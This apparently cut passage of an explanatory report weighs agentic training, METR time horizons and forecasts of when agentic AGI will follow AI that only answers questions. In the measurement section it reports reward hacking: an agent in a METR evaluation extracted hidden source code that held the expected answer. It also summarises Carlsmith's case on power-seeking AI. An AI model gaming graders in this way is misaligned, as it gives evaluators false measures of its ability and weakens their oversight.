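Training on agentic tasks complicates all these comparisons, because it can teach a model skills that the scaffold once had to provide. Early researchers often counted improvements from training and scaffolds together. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed "post-training enhancements", which included scaffolds, better prompts, tools and extra training. They estimated that, for most enhancements, a developer would have needed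 more than five times as much computing power in the original training to get the same improvement, and for some, more than 20 times as much.

If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a fivefold gain would equal about 14 months of that growth and a twentyfold gain about 26. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results for particular benchmarks, without running new experiments. The gains from two enhancements that solve the same problem also can't simply be added. The estimates are now mostly of historical interest, since developers routinely build many of these improvements into their models.

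The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Suppose an agent tries eight times to correct the museum's insurance list and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. If the agent opened the loan agreement more often in the successful attempts than in the failed ones, it becomes more likely to open it in future.

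If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A good scaffold can therefore help during training, even if the finished model no longer needs it, by producing the first successes for the model to learn from.

Lau and colleagues tried this by training two openly available models on 80 of their banking tasks and testing them on the other 20. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, from 1% to 13%, and the score of a 32-billion-parameter version from 3% to 12%. After training, the smaller model scored much higher than the untrained model eight times its size. The trained models also used their tools more often. Both trained models still scored very low, and 20 tasks is a small test.

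Guo and colleagues expect the scaffold to continue connecting the model to its surroundings, storing records and enforcing safety limits, even as training moves more skills into the model.

Zhang and colleagues think that scaffolds will remain important as models improve. A model can only react to what the scaffold shows it, and as models improved, Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of their scaffold instead of removing them. This is a good reason to expect every agent to need some scaffold, but people may not have to write it, since GPT-6 Astra wrote the one it used to win NetHack.

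### Would a scaffold be enough without agentic training?

The success of simple loops in 2026 is limited evidence about whether a short scaffold could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent. Opus 4.5 solves three-quarters of a set of software problems in a 100-line scaffold, but Anthropic had already trained the model to work on such problems. The same model can look like a tool in a chat window, though it still has the skills of an agent.

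None of the experiments above tested a model that had only learned to predict text. Results for older models are the closest substitute, because developers had trained them much less for long tasks. Guo and colleagues give these figures for WebArena, which tests agents on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites:

| Model | Minimal baseline | With fuller scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 22.0% to 29.1% |
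| GPT-4 | 14.9% | 20.2% to 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 19.2% to 54.6% |
| GPT-5 | Not listed | 71.2% |

The best scaffold took GPT-4o more than two-thirds of the way from its baseline to GPT-5's result. Developers clearly hadn't got all they could from these models in 2023, so someone who judged GPT-4 by AutoGPT would have underestimated it. But even with its best scaffold, GPT-4 failed two-thirds of the tasks, which are far shorter than running an exhibition. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had also learned to follow instructions, so they weren't pure predictors either.

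A better test would start with two copies of a model trained only to predict text. Researchers would train one copy to answer difficult questions and the other to complete long tasks, using the same amount of computation, and then run both in the same scaffolds. If the first copy soon caught up with the second as people improved its scaffold, a tool-AGI might become an agent within weeks. If it stayed far behind, the developer would also need time for agentic training.

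That training may not take long for a company that already does it routinely, at least for tasks such as programming, where an agent can make thousands of attempts and a computer can grade them. Training an agent for six-month projects is harder. A lender may take three weeks to answer the agent's letter, and nobody can stage the same exhibition eight times to see which attempt works best. Developers would have to use simulated lenders, or hope that skills from shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. A tool-AGI might help build the simulations, but somebody would still have to test whether an agent trained on them could run a real exhibition.

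## How far does AI's ability to act trail its ability to answer?

The gap depends on the kind of task. On well-defined software tasks, AI's ability to act is no longer far behind its ability to answer. By spring 2026, the best agent could probably finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Agents did much worse at everyday research and office work, where people often had to step in. The best-known measurement mainly covers software.

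### How METR measures a time horizon

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

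METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. A program grades the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. If *T* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the task's length, the chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When β = 1, this is the simple formula from Hilton's argument about difficulty.

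METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, which gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

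The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty, not how long the AI worked. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent could also run all night and still fail a task that takes a person ten minutes.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and the next step depends on what has already failed. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of the ability to act, at least in software.

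METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How quickly horizons have grown

METR published its first results in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* based the seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier on 170 tasks and 12 models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time then depended on which years METR included:

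| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days becomes 3.6 times as long, while one that doubles every 89 days becomes 17 times as long. The estimated doubling time for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023.

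Growth sped up on both sets of tasks, but the revision made it look faster by changing the estimates for models that hadn't themselves changed:

| Model | Original 50% horizon | Revised 50% horizon | Likely range after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
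| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore also assumes that future work will resemble these 228 tasks.

In spring 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview, more than seven times the 25 minutes it originally reported for GPT-5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's first paper, found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, the preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours.

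### Where the tasks run out

When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. The long tasks also have the least reliable timings. When METR revised the set, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

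In June 2026, METR (2026) took a shortcut by running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks, but still couldn't establish an upper limit. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

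Cheating also complicates these measurements. An automatic grader makes a task easy to score, but the agent can exploit it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

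In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR has begun to try other ways to measure them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model extra training, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

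That method isn't capped at 16 hours, because it compares people using different models instead of looking for the longest task a model can finish. But it measures what a person and an AI achieve together. A tool that gave excellent advice could score as well as an agent, so the result can't show when AI will be able to do the work without the person.

### Answering questions, writing software and using a computer

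METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to benchmarks from other fields. As of early 2025, the horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen or a web page was about 50 times shorter, roughly one to four minutes.

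METR's software tasks require an agent, but their time horizon was in the same range as the one for science questions, which only require an answer. The big drop was between two kinds of action, so it doesn't measure the gap between answering and acting. The figures are rough because the benchmarks weren't designed for this comparison, but a factor of 50 is too large for that to explain.

Poor control of the mouse may explain much of the drop. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. An AI that knows which button to press but misses it is failing at perception or mouse control rather than at pursuing a goal. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that the median OSWorld task took people about 112 seconds. People succeeded on about 73% of the tasks, and the best AI systems of the time on slightly more than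 40%.

AI has become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, and Sol about 75. These are the AI's running times, so they can't be converted into a time horizon, but they suggest that the new tasks involve much more than a few clicks. If so, the old factor of 50 is probably out of date.

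Even so, Astra did better at answering. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The two percentages come from unrelated tests, but Epoch AI's indexes give a similar impression. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. So the best model at answering mathematics problems wasn't the best at programming, though that could simply reflect what each company trained its model to do.

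### Open mathematics problems and everyday research tasks

Results from OpenAI in late 2026 make the gap look very large. On 6 October, it released 722 papers on 372 open mathematics problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof that a computer can check. Most results came from a single prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

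Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finished the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the shares completed with no human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

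Agents' success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models.

One OpenAI model solved problems that mathematicians could not, while OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of the jobs that would take a researcher an afternoon. The two results also differ in other ways, so they are only tentative evidence that AI is far better at answering than at acting.

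One difference is the success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is acceptable for a mathematician attempting famous problems but not for an assistant completing assignments. The mathematics results show the hardest things AI can sometimes do, while the research figures show how reliably it does ordinary things. On GPT-5's curve, tasks with a 9% chance of success are about 16 times as long as those with a 50% chance, so much of the contrast would remain even if the model were equally good at both kinds of work.

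The mathematics results also involved more than answering. They took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. In that time, a model can try an approach, find that it fails, and switch to another, much as an agent does. Dent reports that OpenAI described the process as a prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how most of the others were produced.

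Still, this differed from running an exhibition because the problem stays the same while the model works on it, and nothing is lost if an attempt fails. An agent running an exhibition has to deal with lenders who change their minds, and it can't take back a letter it has sent.

OpenAI's research figures should also be read with care. Its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and that OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. In the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since the researcher may have changed what they wanted.

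The rise between March and October is also uncertain. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave the agents harder work over time, and overstate it if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

### Is the problem agency or checking?

The gap has two plausible explanations. Models may know enough but be bad at pursuing a goal over many steps. Or they may do badly when nobody can easily check the result, whether the task requires an answer or a long series of actions.

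Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a view close to the second reading. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Checking probably matters so much because a computer can grade thousands of proofs or programs for reinforcement learning, but not thousands of choices of research topic. An agent can also fix its mistakes more easily when a failed test reveals them.

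METR's results support this reading. All its tasks require an agent, and the Mythos preview could probably complete half of those that take people 16 hours. OpenAI's agents later finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour workplace tasks without help. Both sets of tasks required action, so a general inability to act can't explain the difference. METR also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their measured performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score, even though the change in scoring didn't make the tasks require more action.

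METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas ordinary work depends on old conversations and things that nobody wrote down. Some of the difference in how AI performs on the two may therefore come from missing information rather than from problems with agency or checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general capability index, and missing information may partly explain this result too.

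The rejected research papers also fit both readings. To write a good paper, an agent has to choose a question, keep going through weeks of experiments, and abandon ideas that don't work. That requires a lot of agency, and the result is hard to check. OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, but this could mean that agents planned badly or researchers preferred to do the planning themselves.

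OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't fit either reading neatly. Monitoring a training run means watching it for a long time and reacting when something goes wrong. That sounds more agentic than writing code that serves models, yet agents were three times as likely to succeed at it. If checking were the main problem, the code should have been easier, because people can run it and measure its speed. Writing that code may just be harder.

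On balance, the evidence favours the second reading for tasks that take up to about two working days, since agents can already complete many software tasks of that length when the results are easy to check. The evidence is much less informative about projects that last months, because these are usually also hard to check, and there are almost no human timings for tasks of that length.

How far apart the two kinds of AGI should arrive depends on which reading is right. If agency is the problem, AI could answer nearly any question years before it could run a project. But AI should also struggle with questions such as "Which of these five research ideas is worth two years of work?" if the problem is checking. A non-agentic AGI that had to answer those well would also be delayed, and might arrive only shortly before an agentic one. A definition based on exam questions would avoid this delay,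 because exam questions have known answers.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The cleanest test would vary agency and checking independently, using tasks that take people equally long and come with all the information they need:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Prove a theorem | Choose the most promising research idea |
| Act over many steps | Repair a program until its tests pass | Run a research project or an exhibition |

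AI should do badly across the bottom row if agency is the problem, and throughout the right-hand column if checking is. It already does well at proving theorems and repairing programs, and badly at running research projects, so the top-right case is the most informative. Researchers could give AI systems and human experts the same evidence from an unfinished study, ask each what to do next, and have other experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Those grades would be less reliable than a test of a program, but having several graders per answer would help. If AI matched the experts here and still couldn't carry out the project, agency would look much more likely to be the problem.

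Another test would use failed runs. Suppose an agent has been organising the museum's exhibition for four months when it ignores a lender's email about a damaged frame, and the lender withdraws the painting. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the complete record up to that email and ask what the curator should do next. If the copy's answer is to phone the lender at once, the agent had the necessary judgement but didn't use it while working, which is a failure of agency. If the copy also ignores the email, a tool would have failed in the same way. The researchers would also have to ask at ordinary moments, because if they asked only after important events, the question itself would be a hint.

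## How many years does requiring an agent add to a forecast?

If time horizons keep growing at the rates METR has measured, agents should be able to do a month's work alone between one and three and a half years after spring 2026. A non-agentic AGI that arrived in the meantime would precede such agents by less than that. If current methods can't produce such an agent, requiring one could add ten years or more to a forecast. Forecasters have mostly quantified agency by estimating how much more computation training an agent takes, or how long agents will take to master longer tasks.

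### Effective horizon length

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a company could afford to train "transformative" AI. Such AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The anchors are comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain does.

One input to the estimate is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. When developers train a model to predict the next word, they can correct it after every word. But if they are training a model to run exhibitions, they may have to let it work through six months of a simulated exhibition before they know how well it did, so each correction would take far more computation.

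Cotra's formula is:

```
training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)
```

*F* is the number of calculations the model does per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of examples needed to train a model of that size. *H* multiplies everything else, so if each example has to be a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

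Cotra used the formula to estimate the cost of training a model to learn new video games as quickly as people do. A person typically needs several hours to learn an unfamiliar game well, and she assumed an effective horizon of one hour, about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 calculations per subjective second. With *K* = 1,700, α = 0.8 and *H* = 3,600, training takes about 2 × 10^25 calculations, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. If one second of play were enough to judge the model, the cost would drop to about $56,000.

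For a transformative model roughly the size of a human brain, she considered three ranges of horizon length:

| Version | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 calculations |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | About 1 year | 10^38 |

Horizon length is the part of Cotra's model that comes closest to agency, because it accounts for the training compute needed to learn to do well over months instead of seconds. It isn't the same as agency, though, because a model that only answers "Will this drug harm anyone within ten years?" may have to wait years for feedback, while an agent can learn from quick feedback on each step.

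### Does an agent need long training examples?

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

She argues for a long horizon because a transformative model would have to take over unfamiliar jobs or do original research, so it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution probably gave people that ability by selecting animals over lifetimes of months or years. Developers might also have to watch two similar models for months to find out which learns a job better. Patel later made a related complaint that language models never learned what his audience liked.

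But there are several ways to avoid long examples. People can reward an action that looks sensible without waiting for its results, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth. A long task may also consist of short ones. In a summary of Cotra's work, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and can write an essay by repeating this. Some skills carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough.

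If training mixes short and long examples, the effective horizon is their average length, which even a few long examples can dominate. If 1% of them last a year and the rest a second, the average is nearly four days. Cotra also considered a gradual mixture, in which some share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. In the 80% case, short skills carry over well to long projects, so requiring an agent adds little to the computation needed for training, whereas in the 20% case it adds an enormous amount.

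### The gap between the short and long versions

Cotra combined these versions with other biological comparisons and got a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reran the model with some of his own assumptions, including less spending on AI. Taken separately, the short-horizon version gave a date between 2030 and 2070, while the long-horizon version gave only a 40% chance by 2100. In that rerun, needing year-long examples added at least 30 years.

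The gap shrinks if computation grows faster. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Cotra's medians for the short and long versions differ by a factor of ten million. For example, effective compute would take 12.6 years to grow by that factor at the slower rate and 6.8 years at the faster one.

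Cotra's own model gives a longer gap than 12.6 years because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that no company would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on training a model, and that computation would eventually stop getting much cheaper.

### What Cotra and her critics have revised

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Alexander thinks her main mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They improved by about 200% a year. Cotra had said at the time that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. In 2025, John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's successor to the model and got AGI in 2030.

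Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because keeping only the version with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the overall forecast. This is true of the average, because the early and late versions roughly cancel out, but someone who was sure of the long version would still have given a much later date than someone who was sure of the short one.

He also says that METR's results rule out the short version, since agents can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long the training examples have to be. Developers trained today's agents largely on predicting the next word before rewarding them for completing tasks. The agents' success at longer tasks is therefore evidence that short training examples teach longer work better than Cotra feared.

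*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes the more basic criticism that developers can save a lot of computation by reusing what a model learned on other tasks, or by starting with easy tasks and moving on to harder ones. Multiplying the computation by the full horizon length therefore gives a poor estimate for long tasks.

Cotra now prefers to forecast a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a milestone she proposed early in 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Such a population would have the robots, chip factories and power plants it needed to keep copying itself if every human died. She thought it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. This milestone requires far more than agency, so her forecast can't show how many years agency adds. She also wrote that agents struggled with long projects partly because they were worse than people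 at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly, not only because their scaffolds were poor.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Joseph Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, included agency in the definition of what he was forecasting. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that give people significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
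- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what they could do by gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, and an 80% chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them. Together these give a 52% chance of both. He gave no separate probability for systems with advanced capability alone, so his figures don't show how much later he expected agentic systems.

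The 80% does show that he took seriously the possibility that people could build powerful planning agents but have no strong reason to, for example because tools might be good enough. That now looks less likely, since agents are already among AI companies' main products.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. Its main milestones are:

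| Milestone | When it is reached |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

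All three require agents. A company couldn't lay off its engineers if somebody still had to decide what to program next and notice when the code broke.

The project's original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. A forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need. The model uses the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires, and then estimates when the leading company will have it. It also simulates how automated coding speeds up progress after that date.

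In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows the right figure, and that any finite horizon may be too short. They also say people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon should come more easily than the last, and that the answer can change the date enormously.

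They prefer to extrapolate "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

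This method doesn't require deciding how long a task an agent must be able to do. But the current uplift is hard to measure. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but warned that this was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably an overestimate.

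After weighing several methods, the three forecasters still disagreed by more than two years about the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

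### The November 2026 update

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

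The main reason for the change was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, in which it studied internal data and interviewed employees. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

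They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

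These estimates agree quite well, but they all depend on data about Anthropic. If METR misjudged the speed-up or Anthropic's employees overestimated the help they get from AI, several of the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, but it left the supporting evidence out of the public version of its report. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable results. AI does best on such tasks, so its progress in choosing research projects or judging unclear results may be slower.

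The update persuaded some people who had expected slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Mowshowitz also reports that there are many sceptics.

### Why an agentic milestone can come first

An AI that replaces every researcher at Anthropic must be an agent, but it doesn't have to be good at everything. It might be unable to spot a forged painting or advise a family on a funeral. A non-agentic AGI that had to match people at every task would need to do both.

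The 2023 survey's median for machines that can do every task was 2047, while Lifland and colleagues now give 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Switching from the survey's definition to theirs adds an explicit requirement for agency, yet moves the date 20 years earlier. The definitions also differ in breadth and physical work, and the forecasts come from different people at different times, so this doesn't mean that agency makes AI easier to build. The ordering rule from the start still holds when the rest of the definition stays the same.

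Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer to most definitions of AGI because it requires breadth as well as agency. Lifland and colleagues think it might soon follow the Superhuman AI Researcher, since automated researchers could work on whatever AI still does badly. On that view, AI gains agency first, which then helps it gain breadth.

### Illustration: from an hour's work to a month's

Time horizons give a simple way to estimate the wait for an agent that can do longer projects:

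```
lag = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)
```

Suppose agents can do tasks that take a person one hour, and a forecaster's definition of AGI requires them to do tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. The task length has to double about 7.4 times, which takes about 30 months if it doubles every four months and about 52 months if it doubles every seven.

One hour is a convenient starting point, but the best agents had passed it by 2026. The table adds two calculations that start from the figures for Anthropic's Mythos preview in spring 2026, and one that uses Kokotajlo's requirement of a working year:

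| Present horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Lag if it doubles every 4 months | Lag if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 month | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 1 month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 1 month | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 1 year | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

Because the horizon grows by doubling, large disagreements about the required horizon have a modest effect on the lag. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one. The doubling time matters more, changing the lag by more than two years in the last row.

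Requiring an agent adds the full lag to a forecast only if a non-agentic AGI already exists at the start. Suppose non-agentic AGI arrives in 24 months and agents that can work for a month arrive in 30. Requiring such an agent then adds six months. If non-agentic AGI instead takes 40 months because it has to be an expert in every field, those agents will already exist when it arrives, so requiring one adds nothing.

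### Illustration: disagreement about current methods

Extending a trend assumes that current methods will keep working. Now suppose two forecasters agree that non-agentic AGI will arrive in 2027. They also agree that agentic AGI will follow in 2028 if current methods are enough, but not until 2037 if they aren't. They disagree only about how likely current methods are to be enough:

| Forecaster | Agentic AGI in 2028 | Agentic AGI in 2037 | Median | Average delay after 2027 |
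|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 20% | 2028 | 2.8 years |
| Sceptic | 40% | 60% | 2037 | 6.4 years |

The medians are nine years apart, although the average delays differ by only 3.6 years, because the median jumps from 2028 to 2037 when the probability that current methods are enough falls below 50%. Two forecasters who put that probability at 51% and 49% would publish dates nine years apart even though they agree about almost everything. Publishing the two probabilities would be much more informative than publishing the median.

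People can still disagree in this way after they agree on a definition. Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different views.

For software, the evidence from 2026 supports the optimist more than the sceptic, as agents have improved quickly without a fundamentally new method. The evidence is weaker for projects like an exhibition, so someone who shares Ruthenis's view that language models lack agency altogether could still reasonably give the sceptic's 40% for those.

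### What if the trend changes?

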